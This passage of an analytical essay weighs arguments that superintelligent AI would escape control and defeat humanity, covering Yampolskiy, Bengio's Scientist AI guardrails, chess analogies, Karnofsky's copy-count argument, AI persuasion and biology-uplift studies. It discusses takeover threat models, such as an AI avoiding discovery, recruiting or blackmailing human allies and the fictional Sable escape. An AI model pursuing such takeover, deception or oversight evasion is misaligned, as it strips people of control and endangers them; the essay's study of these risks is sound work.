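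Provably safe AI is still mostly a research direction. Melo and colleagues illustrate their approach with examples and models, which fall far short of a proof about a system that can do original science. But a system can be safe without a proof. As Alfonseca and colleagues point out, nobody has proved that opening a phone app won't start a nuclear war, and people open apps anyway. They aren't sure that this kind of practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. Yudkowsky doesn't ask for a proof of safety, so the lack of one doesn't establish his claim.

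### From unpredictability to uncontrollability

Yampolskiy notes that the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues covers only arbitrary programs, and he combines it with many other results rather than relying on the halting problem. He mainly argues, roughly, that people can't verify that a superintelligence is safe because they can't predict what it will do or fully understand its explanations. Without verification they can have no guarantee of safety, and he considers partial safety inadequate where extinction is possible.

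In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) claims that nobody can precisely and consistently predict which actions a smarter-than-human system will take, even if they know its final goals. His proof is that if a person could predict all the system's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict all its decisions.

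The argument works only against a claim to predict everything. A weak chess player can often predict that Stockfish will recapture a queen, and can be certain that it will make a legal move. Yampolskiy allows that statistical predictions can do better than chance. To control a system, people need to rule out the fatal actions, which they may be able to do without knowing what it will do next. Ruling out actions is easier in chess, because the rules define every possible move. Nobody has a list of everything a superintelligence could do, so its makers might fail to block an action they had never imagined.

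The step about explanations has a similar gap. Yampolskiy argues that for some of a superintelligence's decisions, no explanation will be both fully accurate and comprehensible to people. A human brain has a finite number of possible states, so it can't fully represent a mind with many more. That is plausible, but people rarely need full understanding to check a result. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that two large numbers multiply to give a third, even if only a supercomputer could have found them. Many plans are harder to check. A government might confirm every calculation in an AI's thousand-page plan for ending poverty and still miss a side effect that the AI had intended.

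He also cites control theory, the study of how to regulate machines. W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of the field, pointed out that a regulator that reacts only to errors can never be perfect, because if it removed every error it would have nothing to react to. This matters only if people need such a regulator to be perfect. A thermostat works this way and still keeps a house warm, since being a degree too cold for ten minutes does no harm, but an error by a superintelligence might be fatal.

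Yampolskiy thinks every security system eventually fails, but no theorem establishes that an imperfect system must. Whether failure is likely depends on how the risk changes over time. If a system has a constant 1% chance of a fatal failure each year, the chance of surviving a century is about 37%. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total risk over all future time stays below 2%. People might not be able to reduce the risk that fast, and growing capabilities might increase it instead.

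Yampolskiy bases another argument on four degrees of control. Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for orders, and takes the passenger to the gym because exercise would do them good.

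He tries to refute explicit control with a paradox. An AI ordered to "Disobey!" can't follow the order, because obeying it would mean disobeying it, and vice versa. A soldier couldn't follow that order either, yet armies still function. The paradox shows that no agent can carry out every sentence phrased as a command, but it gives no reason to think that an AI would ignore a command to stop.

His case against delegated control is better. An AI that decides what is good for people and acts on it whether or not they agree has taken control from them, even if it is kind. He thinks the intermediate forms trade safety against control and guarantee neither. But he also writes that a system somewhere between the extremes could be "very beneficial and present only a limited degree of risk". This is hard to reconcile with his statement that partial safety doesn't exist where extinction is at stake.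 A 1% chance of extinction would be terrible, but much better than a 99% chance.

"Nobody can make this 100% safe" is true of almost everything, and it is compatible with a tiny probability of disaster. To support a 99.99% probability, Yampolskiy needs evidence that control will nearly always fail. One of his arguments is that nobody has shown the problem to be solvable, and that the burden of proof lies with those who think it is. That may be a good rule for deciding whether to build a superintelligence, but it doesn't tell us how probable success is, because we would also lack a solution today if the problem were difficult but solvable. Yampolskiy still wants researchers to keep trying. He thinks more effort would make AI safer, and suggests using collections of narrow AI systems in place of one general one.

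### Infants, experts and tigers

Controlling a smarter system might be impossible in principle, even if no proof rules it out. People usually support that claim with analogies. One writer Yampolskiy quotes says humans control tigers because we are smarter, and that we might lose control if something smarter than us appeared. In the discussion with Shapira, a participant made the same point by asking how things had gone for the orangutans.

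Tigers and orangutans didn't design humans, so they had no say in what humans would want and no chance to test early humans and change them. The AI researchers Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, also quoted by Yampolskiy, call the power to choose an AI's goals humanity's one key advantage. How much this advantage helps depends on whether training can instil the goals that developers choose, which Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about. The animal analogy is a fair warning about what happens when a much more capable species has other priorities, but it doesn't show that a more capable AI's priorities must differ from ours.

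A weaker being can be safe without being in control if the stronger one has suitable goals. A baby is helpless, but it gets far more intelligent adults to feed it. Yampolskiy accepts this as a case in which the weaker party's interests prevail, but says that the baby is not in control. He is right, since the parents decide nearly everything, and they look after the baby because evolution and culture have made them care about it. Babies also grow up and take charge of their own lives, which humans living under a superintelligence might never do. If humanity stayed dependent forever, it would be alive and perhaps happy, but it would have lost control over the future.

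People control experts who know more than they do. Patients who can't perform surgery get second opinions, shareholders who may understand little of a company's business can dismiss its managers, and courts punish fraud. These methods often work even when the client can't judge the expert's reasoning. Economists call it a principal–agent problem when one person (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose interests may differ. Bostrom describes the control of superintelligence as a problem of this kind.

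Checks on experts work because the expert is weaker than everyone else combined. A crooked surgeon can't outwit the hospital, the police and all the other surgeons at once. The economist Joshua Gans includes power in his definition of the problem, which arises when an AI has different interests from its maker, could use more resources than its maker holds, and is more powerful than its maker. The analogy with experts gives some hope of controlling AI systems that are cleverer than any individual but weaker than society, though little hope of controlling one that could defeat society. It also refutes the rule that whoever is more intelligent will be in charge. Yampolskiy needs something close to that rule when he says that a controller must be at least as smart as whatever it controls.

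### An AI without goals of its own

Yampolskiy summarises his dilemma as "unrestricted intelligence can't be controlled and restricted intelligence can't outperform." Yoshua Bengio thinks restricting an AI's goals but not its understanding may avoid this dilemma. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call such a system Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*.

They think the probability of a catastrophe is very hard to estimate and don't claim that doom is near-certain, but they think a catastrophe would be severe enough to justify caution. They blame the danger on agency, the ability to act on the world in pursuit of goals. AI companies are trying to build agents, and nobody yet knows how to give an agent goals that reliably avoid unwanted behaviour. They think instrumental convergence adds to the danger.

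A Scientist AI would have a world model, which would generate theories to explain the data it receives, and a second part that would use those theories to answer questions, giving each answer a probability. If someone asked whether a drug would cure a disease, the system might put the chance at 30%, without trying to bring about either result. Language models learn to imitate what people write, but a Scientist AI would treat it as evidence to explain. If an engineer wrote that a bridge was safe, the system would consider whether the engineer was right, mistaken or lying.

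Even a prediction can influence events. A forecast that one candidate will win an election may persuade the other's supporters to stay at home, and a system rewarded for accuracy might learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest asking the AI what would happen if it did not exist or had no effect. This removes the reward for influencing events, but the answer may be wrong about the real world, where people do read the forecast.

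Some researchers expect an AI system trained to estimate probabilities from data to become safer with more computing power. Its training objective would have a single best solution, the correct probabilities, and more computation should bring the system closer to it. A more powerful agent, by contrast, gets better at exploiting flaws in the goal it was given. But any real version of this system will have finite computing power, and being close to the right probabilities on average doesn't guarantee a good answer to a particular question, even if everyone's survival depends on it.

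Goals might also re-emerge in a system designed to have none. Bengio and colleagues propose several precautions against this, such as keeping the training objective separate from events in the real world and giving the system no lasting memory of its own activity. They call the design safe, but they describe these precautions as reducing the risk of hidden agency. Experiments on weaker versions could begin to test whether the precautions would be enough.

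A user could supply the goals instead. Suppose someone asks the AI which action is most likely to make them a billion dollars, carries it out, reports what happened and asks again. The person and the AI together behave like an agent, and a short program could replace the person. Refusing dangerous questions would help, but the system would need to recognise them. Several years before this proposal, Rob Bensinger told Yampolskiy that building tools instead of agents didn't look workable, and that to the extent it was, he thought it would lead to much the same hazards.

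Even if a Scientist AI worked perfectly, other companies could still build agents. Yudkowsky's objection to weak, safe systems applies here unless the Scientist AI can do something about those agents. Bengio and colleagues hope it would do this by helping researchers design a safe superintelligence and by acting as a guardrail for agents that people build anyway. The guardrail would estimate the probability that each action an agent proposes would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high.

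The limit would have to be extremely low. If the guardrail allowed any action with up to a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, and an agent took a million independent actions at that limit, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%. To keep the total risk to one in a million, the guardrail would have to block every action with more than about a one-in-a-trillion chance. It would also have to estimate such tiny probabilities correctly for actions nobody had tried.

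## Predicting the result without predicting the moves

When people ask how a superintelligence would defeat humanity, Yudkowsky answers that he can't know, because working out its plan would take a mind as good as the machine's. Critics find this evasive, but people often have good grounds for predicting who will win a contest even when they have no idea how. The premise that an AI would win depends heavily on whether a conflict with a superintelligence is that kind of contest.

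### Vinge's wall and the chess engine

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, once tried to write a story about a human with vastly amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story. An author can call a character a genius, but still has to think up every brilliant thing the character does. Vinge later wrote of "an opaque wall across the future". In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen applies that phrase to the difficulty of describing what a superintelligence would do.

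Yudkowsky named Vingean uncertainty after Vernor Vinge. It means that we can't predict what a smarter agent will do, but can predict that it will achieve its goal. According to Arbital, the smarter the agent is, the less sure we become of its next move and the more sure we become of the outcome.

The usual example is the chess program Stockfish. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that anyone who could predict Stockfish's moves would have to be at least as good at chess, since they could play the moves they predicted. No human can do that, but anyone can predict that Stockfish would beat an amateur.

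In a 2008 essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asked what a belief like this means. He imagined Garry Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster. Someone who barely plays chess can only guess that each man will make the best move she can see, so her belief that Kasparov is stronger doesn't change her guesses. It does lead her to predict that he will win, which she can check at the end of the game.

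Suppose she assigns well-calibrated odds to Stockfish's possible moves, so that moves she calls 20% likely happen 20% of the time. If a machine that picked moves at random according to her odds replaced Stockfish, her forecasts of single moves would be about as good as before, but the machine would lose to any decent player. Her confidence that Stockfish will win therefore comes from her belief that it can work out where each move leads better than she can, not from her odds on its moves. If Stockfish leaves its queen where a pawn can take it, she should suspect that taking it would be a mistake.

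Chess players measure how safe such a prediction is with the Elo rating system. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the formula for the stronger player's expected score is:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point.

| Rating lead | Stronger player's expected score per game |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
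| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

The best chess engines are rated roughly 800 points above the best humans, which implies an expected score of about 99%. That could mean 98 wins and two draws in a hundred games. The comparison is loose because engines get their ratings mostly by playing each other. If its five premises are equally likely, the argument for near-certain doom requires about 99% confidence that the AI would win.

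### A cold wind in the eleventh century

In a 2023 TED talk, Yudkowsky imagined sending the design for an air conditioner back to the eleventh century. Even if the drawings were detailed enough for people to build it, he said, they would be surprised when cold air came out. An air conditioner compresses a gas, which heats it, and lets that heat escape outdoors. It then lets the gas expand, which makes it colder than the room. Nobody in the eleventh century knew how a gas's pressure affects its temperature, so a craftsman could have studied every pipe without seeing what the machine was for.

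Yudkowsky thinks people facing a superintelligence would be in a worse position than a chess player who loses to Stockfish. The chess player knows the rules and can replay the game to confirm that every move was legal. Arbital calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people can't hold all its options in their minds, and strongly uncontainable when they wouldn't recognise its winning plan even if they saw it, because the plan relied on facts they didn't know. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence would be strongly uncontainable. When he describes a route to catastrophe, such as an engineered disease or molecular machines, he offers it as a lower bound on what the AI could do.

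The air conditioner is a convincing example partly because we already know that it works. Many other designs that would have baffled someone in the eleventh century, such as perpetual-motion machines, do not. The example shows that people can fail to recognise a method that works, but not how many such methods remain to be found or whether any would help an AI defeat humanity. Developing air conditioning also took thermometers, air pumps and a long series of measurements, not just thought.

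Some things about a superintelligence are predictable. Nielsen (2025) notes in *ASI existential risk* that it couldn't prove that 2 + 2 = 5 or break the laws of physics, and probably couldn't solve the halting problem. Any factories it built would need energy and give off heat. Games offer mixed evidence on how strange superior play looks. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess without studying human games, rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, and experts can follow most of its moves. Go was more of a shock. Nielsen recalls that after the program AlphaGo Master had beaten the best players, Ke Jie, one of the strongest ever, said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

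### Goals, advantages and luck

It is easy to predict that Stockfish will beat a human at chess, for three reasons. We know its goal, because programmers built it to win. We know its advantage is large, because ratings summarise thousands of games. And skill decides the result, because both sides start with the same pieces and can see the whole board. A conflict with a superintelligence might differ in each respect.

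In *AI Superseding Humanity is a GOOD Thing?!*, Shapira put the chess analogy to a supporter of faster AI development who goes by Lumpenspace, and he called it stupid. He asked whether a mouse should model a human as an agent that is going to win at taking cheese. The mouse would be right that it couldn't keep cheese from a human who wanted it, but wrong to assume that humans care about the cheese. Most humans ignore mice, and some set traps for hygiene, which no mouse could understand. A mouse that knew only that humans were cleverer couldn't tell whether it would live.

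Yudkowsky can reply that the exact goal doesn't matter if nearly every goal would give an AI a reason to remove humans. That is a fair answer, but the forecast then depends on the premise that few goals leave room for humans, which the chess analogy doesn't support. An AI that was certain to get its way might still leave people alone if it were slightly fond of them.

Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss the question of whether Stockfish really "wants" to win as a matter of definition. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects that the answer affects what we should predict. Stockfish beats people at chess and, as far as anyone can tell, isn't conscious, so winning doesn't require consciousness. But Stockfish also pursues no goals away from the chessboard. An AI that pursued goals only within the task in front of it would be much less dangerous than one with lasting aims, however well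 each played, and nobody can tell from an AI's playing strength which kind it is.

The size of the advantage is also less certain than in chess. Stockfish earned its rating by winning games. A superintelligence is better than people at science, planning and persuasion by definition, but nobody has seen one fight a civilisation. A forum post, *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, tries to remove this uncertainty by defining intelligence as the ability to choose what happens even against active opposition. By that definition a more intelligent AI automatically wins. But then we couldn't say whether a machine that outperformed every scientist and general was more intelligent than humanity until we saw who won.

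The post's better argument is that a small but consistent edge is enough to predict the result. In its example, a team video game, a player who gains 1,500 rating points raises the team's odds of winning from even to three to one. The top rating, about 14,000, is eight such steps above the average of 2,000, so the odds triple eight times, to 6,561 to one. Repeating a contest also magnifies a small edge. Someone with a 52% chance of winning each of 101 independent contests has about a 66% chance of winning most of them. With 10,001 contests, the chance is above 99.9%.

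That arithmetic assumes that a player who loses one contest gets to play the next. An AI planning a takeover may not get another try if it fails while people can still switch it off. If it had to avoid discovery on 20 separate occasions, with a 90% chance of success each time, it would have only about a 12% chance of avoiding discovery on all of them.

Skill also matters more in some contests than in others. A superintelligence couldn't beat a careful ten-year-old at noughts and crosses, where correct play by both sides always leads to a draw, and it couldn't expect to profit from a fair roulette wheel. War and politics lie somewhere between roulette and chess. They leave far more room for skill than noughts and crosses does, but the two sides rarely start with equal forces, as they do in chess.

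### Playing without a queen

Chess players can compare skill with material by having the stronger side start without some of its pieces. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman has estimated that a pawn is worth about 200 rating points, and beginners learn that a queen is worth nine pawns. By this reckoning, an engine rated 3,500 would play like someone rated 1,700 if it started without its queen. A grandmaster rated 2,500 would then be 800 points ahead and would be expected to score about 99% against it.

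Engines have done better than that in real games. Developers have trained versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, to play at a material disadvantage. These versions avoid exchanging pieces, because exchanges make the missing piece matter more, and steer towards complicated positions where people make mistakes. In fast games, they have beaten grandmasters when starting without a knight, and strong amateurs when starting without the queen. People do much better with more time to think.

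So a material advantage can outweigh superhuman skill in chess, but it counts for less than simple arithmetic suggests, and people could find out how much was needed only by playing. Nobody knows how much is needed outside chess. In a conflict with an AI, humanity would start with nearly all the resources, including the armies, the power stations and the buildings that house the AI's computers. But people can make more kinds of mistakes in a real conflict than in chess, and they might not know that the conflict had started.

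AI can also gain power before any conflict begins. Nielsen answers the claim that people would never give much power to machines by listing cases in which they already have. Guided missiles make life-and-death decisions and sometimes get them wrong. Trading algorithms contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, when markets lost more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to launch a nuclear counterstrike automatically if its leaders were killed. A company that puts AI in charge of its factories for profit gives the AI resources it would otherwise have had to take.

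### What thinking cannot find out

In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) makes a different objection to the comparison with chess. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and is "inherently limited by knowledge about the world attainable only by observation and experimentation". A chess engine has no such limit, because the rules contain everything it needs to know. Pinker wrote the letter after Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, challenged him to a public debate. He takes some dangers of AI seriously, including bioterrorism, cyberattacks and agents without proper constraints, and admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家.

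Alexander replied to the claim that intelligence isn't a single quantity in a public letter of his own. He says that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that he needs nothing more philosophical than that. He cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which one general factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores on tests as different as grammar and software engineering. He also recalls a 2017 spoof which argued that machines could never be larger than humans because size isn't a single quantity either (some people are tall and thin, others short and fat), even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

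In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, Aaronson, a computer scientist, describes email exchanges in 2022 in which Pinker and several other sceptics were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and he was right. His record is a good reason to distrust anyone who says that AI will stop improving just short of human level.

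But a system could surpass people at every mental task and still not know what nobody has measured. Suppose, for example, that small measurement errors double every two days as a weather forecast runs forward. To forecast ten days further ahead with the same accuracy, a forecaster would need measurements 32 times as precise. Better reasoning can improve the model and extract more from the data, but past a certain point only more instruments will help. In *Pinker on alignment and intelligence*, the writer Richard Hanania discusses the same kind of worry with Pinker as diminishing returns to intelligence.

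Nielsen, who is much more worried than Pinker, gives the most useful account of where this limit applies. Some discoveries are hard because even a superintelligence might struggle to come up with the right ideas. Others need resources as well as intelligence. Physicists had to build an enormous particle accelerator to find the Higgs boson, for example. Still others need experiments because the answer depends on accidents of history. Someone with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power might deduce that DNA was possible, but would have to look at living things to learn that humans have it. Nielsen expects medicine, climate science and psychology to keep needing observations for this reason.

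Thinking can achieve a lot where people already have an accurate theory. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key, could be worked out from ideas about computation that mathematicians already had. AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins from data that biologists had spent decades collecting and publishing. Alexander's example of recent progress, an unreleased OpenAI model that the company says has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, comes from mathematics, where progress doesn't depend on laboratory work. It is impressive evidence of reasoning ability, but it can't show how much a superintelligence would reduce the need for experiments.

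A defender of Yudkowsky's position can answer that an AI could run experiments too, choosing them better than people do and acting on the results without delay. That would help far more in some fields than in others. A program searching for flaws in software can test an idea in less than a second, but a drug trial takes months or years however fast its designers think, because patients' bodies take time to respond. An AI that needed slow physical experiments would also have to rent laboratories, order supplies and deal with people, any of whom might notice something odd. The need for experiments is therefore a better argument against a sudden, invisible victory than against a slow one, and it would do little to prevent an attack that needs only computers and conversation.

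### Winning by numbers, and by talking

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks AI wouldn't need to be smarter than people to defeat them. In the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he asks readers to assume, "for some weird reason", that AI systems with roughly human abilities were coordinating to overthrow humanity. He then estimates how many such systems there could be.

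Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Using a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky estimates that if a company trained the first human-level AI around 2036, the computing power used for training could run several hundred million copies for a year each. That is more than a thousand times Google's staff, more than a hundred times the American armed forces including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers. He compares them to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet, and thinks we would be right to worry about such people even though they had no bodies on Earth.

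The estimate is rough, but the argument can hold even if the error is large. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power, there would still be tens of millions of them, over ten times as many as the armed forces. Karnofsky answers the objection that people could unplug the servers by arguing that the AI systems might recruit human allies, rent property through them, or appear to be doing their ordinary work. He also argues that rival AI systems would fail to keep one another in check if they had more in common with each other than with us. He thinks what matters is the total number and resources of AI systems compared with those of people.

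Karnofsky's argument doesn't rely on unknown science or unimaginable plans, so it is easier to assess than the air conditioner example. It depends instead on the AIs coordinating, which he assumes here without argument. The Hugging Face attack offers some evidence that they could, since hundreds of agents joined in though nobody had told them to cooperate. But hundreds of others did not take part, and a conspiracy of hundreds of millions would have far more members who might expose it.

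Recruiting human allies depends on persuasion. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), two sceptics, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that people owe their power more to tools and institutions than to raw intelligence. They predicted that AI wouldn't do much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. A year later, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reported that AI had out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

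This result counts against the prediction, since giving money away costs the giver something, but it doesn't refute the prediction, because most donors approve of the cause and don't think they are harming themselves. Persuading an engineer to copy a dangerous system's weights, or an officer to ignore an order, would be harder, and colleagues might talk them out of it. Still, persuasion is a contest in which skill evidently matters, and AI already seems to be better at it than the professionals. An AI could also try many people and would need only a few to agree. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of agreeing, approaching 5,000 of them would give it a better than 99% chance of persuading at least one, though thousands of refusals would be hard to keep quiet.

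### Why no scenario satisfies anyone

Even people who accept all this may feel that Yudkowsky asks for too much trust. Nielsen quotes an AI investor's complaint that "the doomers never describe in convincing detail how things will go bad." Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduces a harsher version from the same year, in which Pinker wrote that people worried about AI lay out a chain of abstract reasoning and throw in "one dubious assumption after another".

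Nielsen has some sympathy with the investor but thinks the demand for detail can't be met, whether or not the danger is real. The best evidence that something could kill everyone would be a set of instructions for doing it, and publishing them would create the danger. He therefore thinks people should be glad the public accounts are vague. Also, any route a human can describe in full is one a human could have thought of, so it can't show what a superhuman mind would add, just as Vinge couldn't write the lines for his genius character.

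Another difficulty he raises is that a sufficiently convincing argument for doom would probably prevent it. If somebody in the early 1940s had proved that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere, governments would have been much less likely to build the bomb. If they hadn't built it, the atmosphere would have survived even though the proof was correct. Similarly, the claim that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence would never be decisively tested in a world that took it seriously enough to stop.

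Specific accounts of catastrophe are not much more persuasive than vague ones. In his 2025 talk, Nielsen starts with a doomsday cult that asks a superintelligence for a biological weapon, and goes through the objections a sceptic would raise: developers will train the AI to refuse, such a weapon may be impossible, the information is already on the internet, and hardly anyone wants to end the world. The objection he considers best is that, if all that fails, the police, the regulators and other AI systems will step in. He answers each objection, but every answer raises another question, and he says the scenario isn't meant to convince anyone. Kraus treated the story of Sable in much the same way.

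Refuting a single scenario usually changes the overall probability very little. Suppose an AI has ten independent ways to win, each with a 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 65%, and ruling out one of them lowers it only to 61%. Yudkowsky is therefore right that critics who find a flaw in one scenario haven't shown that humanity is safe. But the ten ways might share a requirement, such as months of secret laboratory work. If critics could show that people would nearly always detect such work, all ten would become unlikely together. Pinker's point about experiments deserves more attention than complaints about Sable because it applies to many routes at once, including ones nobody has described.

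### What could still count as evidence

The claim "It will win, but I can't say how" would be untestable if its defenders accepted only human extinction as evidence. The chess version is easy to test by watching games. The equivalent for AI would be to watch contests between people and systems that are not yet superintelligent, and see how the results change as the systems improve.

Researchers could copy the odds games in a security exercise, for example, by giving an AI less time, computing power and information than the human defenders and finding the handicap at which each side wins half the time. If every new generation of AI could give larger odds, Yudkowsky's prediction would gain support, even if nobody could predict the winning attacks. If the handicap stopped growing while scores on reasoning tests kept rising, that would suggest skill matters less in such contests than in chess.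 Researchers could also count the experiments an AI needs to make a discovery and compare that with the number human scientists needed. A sharp reduction in fields where experiments are slow, such as medicine, would weaken Pinker's objection, but a reduction only in mathematics and software would not.

Such tests are only useful if both sides say beforehand what they expect. Otherwise a sceptic can dismiss every AI victory as a special case, and a believer can blame every defeat on the system not being clever enough yet. The tests would also address only part of the forecast, because a win with heavy handicaps would show that an AI had a large advantage in contests decided by skill, but not what it would do with a real opportunity.

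Nielsen compares the current argument to climate science in the early twentieth century. Two leading scientists, Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström, disagreed about whether carbon dioxide from human activity could warm the planet, because they trusted different simple models. Satisfactory models began to appear in the 1950s and 1960s, and decades of observation then led to a consensus. Nielsen thinks the study of superintelligence is still at the stage of simple models and has an extra difficulty, because a superintelligence might do something decisive that its modellers cannot foresee.

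Nielsen also describes a long email exchange with an acquaintance he greatly respects. Nielsen suspects that cheap and easy ways to end civilisation remain to be discovered, while the acquaintance thinks this extremely unlikely. Neither could prove his view to the other. Nielsen writes that the obvious way to find out is to wait until superintelligence arrives, when one of them will be shocked to learn why he was mistaken, and he hopes to be the one who was wrong.

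## Synthetic biology, and the step from mass death to extinction

Scenarios in which an AI kills everyone often start with biology, because living cells can already do much of what such an AI would need. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of algae, tiny factories that run on sunlight and can double in number in less than a day. Every cell contains ribosomes, molecular machines that build proteins from genetic instructions. Ribosomes are essentially the same in porcupines, fruit flies and bacteria. An AI that could write the right instructions could use existing cells as its factories instead of having to invent new ones.

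An AI could also have people do the physical work. Companies make DNA to order, and contract laboratories run experiments for clients they may never meet. According to AI Frontiers, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI could get people to act for it by paying, persuading or blackmailing them. They cite a language model with its own X account that asked its audience for money to rent a server and now holds more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. Its donors knew they were giving to an AI and presumably enjoyed it, whereas laboratory workers might help without knowing whom they were working for or why, though a long project would give them many chances to become suspicious.

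### What disease does in the book's story

In Part II of the book, a company called Galvanic trains Sable, the AI that escapes and starts a pandemic. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which accompanies a 40-minute video retelling, quotes some of the steps that lead to the pandemic. Sable experiments with versions of itself that are cleverer in one field but "lobotomized so as to follow orders", including one that specialises in biomedicine. The pandemic comes in several waves. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* describes the disease as a cancer engineered in a laboratory and says AI researchers are the first targets.

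This disease kills a great many people and leaves the survivors more dependent on AI, both for treatment and to do the work of the dead. The Spectator's reviewer writes that Sable kills off humanity with it, but humanity's end comes in a later chapter, after Sable has become a superintelligence. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, Yudkowsky and Soares list the technologies in that chapter, which include tiny molecular machines and industry on a scale that boils the oceans. They call the individual technologies speculative, but say the ending is their best guess at what is physically possible.

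They kept atom-by-atom manufacturing out of Part II's account of the takeover. They think a superintelligence would probably have it, or something at least as powerful, but they don't want their argument to depend on it. They also kept the story slow. *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?* explains that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, which would have taken the plot almost straight from its opening to its final chapter. They consider that entirely plausible, but thought readers would find it less so.

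These choices make the takeover easier to believe, but not the extinction. A sceptic about molecular machines can accept everything up to Sable's victory and still ask how the last people die. The book's answer relies on the kind of technology that the earlier chapters avoided.

### What present AI can do in biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best public experiment on whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. The randomised trial, run in the summer of 2025, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half could use the internet but no language models. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous answers)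 switched off. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions, with safety training but no scientific guidance.

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the other 76 (6.6%). A difference of one person is almost no evidence of an effect, and with only nine successes, the trial could have missed a substantial effect in either direction.

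The partial results favoured the group with models. In that group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of those without models, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

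Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. Those using the models found them less helpful as the weeks went by, while those without them became more confident that models would have helped.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reach a more alarming conclusion, arguing from examples that models can already guide motivated users towards developing biological weapons. The two findings are partly compatible, because a model can give good guidance that a beginner lacks the practical skill to follow. But the trial is a reason not to assume that good answers from a model will lead to success in the laboratory.

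The trial is much weaker evidence about superintelligence. The models it used are now more than a year old, and a superintelligence wouldn't need to rely on beginners. It could hire experienced biologists or operate laboratory robots directly. The trial does show that knowing what to do is different from managing to do it, which supports Pinker's point that intelligence can't replace everything learned by experiment. It doesn't show how far a much better adviser with much better helpers could close that gap.

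In another 2025 experiment, Samuel King, Brian Hie and their colleagues used AI to design bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria and can't infect people. *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* describes how models trained on DNA, much as a chatbot is trained on text, wrote complete genomes based on a very small and well-studied bacteriophage. The researchers built and tested about 300 of the designs, and 16 produced working viruses.

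This result shows that AI can write a whole viral genome that evolution never produced. The researchers still had to choose the template, build the candidates and test them, and most failed. A superintelligence might need fewer attempts, but we can't infer from this result how many fewer, or how well the approach would work for anything more complicated.

Anthropic's judgement about its newer models is more worrying than the trial. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. These are a developer's assessments of its own product, and they concern misuse by people, so they reveal little about what an AI would do on its own initiative. But they suggest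 that the trial's small effect on beginners in 2025 is a poor guide to what experts could do with a 2026 model.

### Mirror life

Biologists have already described mirror bacteria as a possible global danger, though nobody yet knows how to build them. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. All known life uses the same form of each main type, with proteins built from left-handed parts and DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each.

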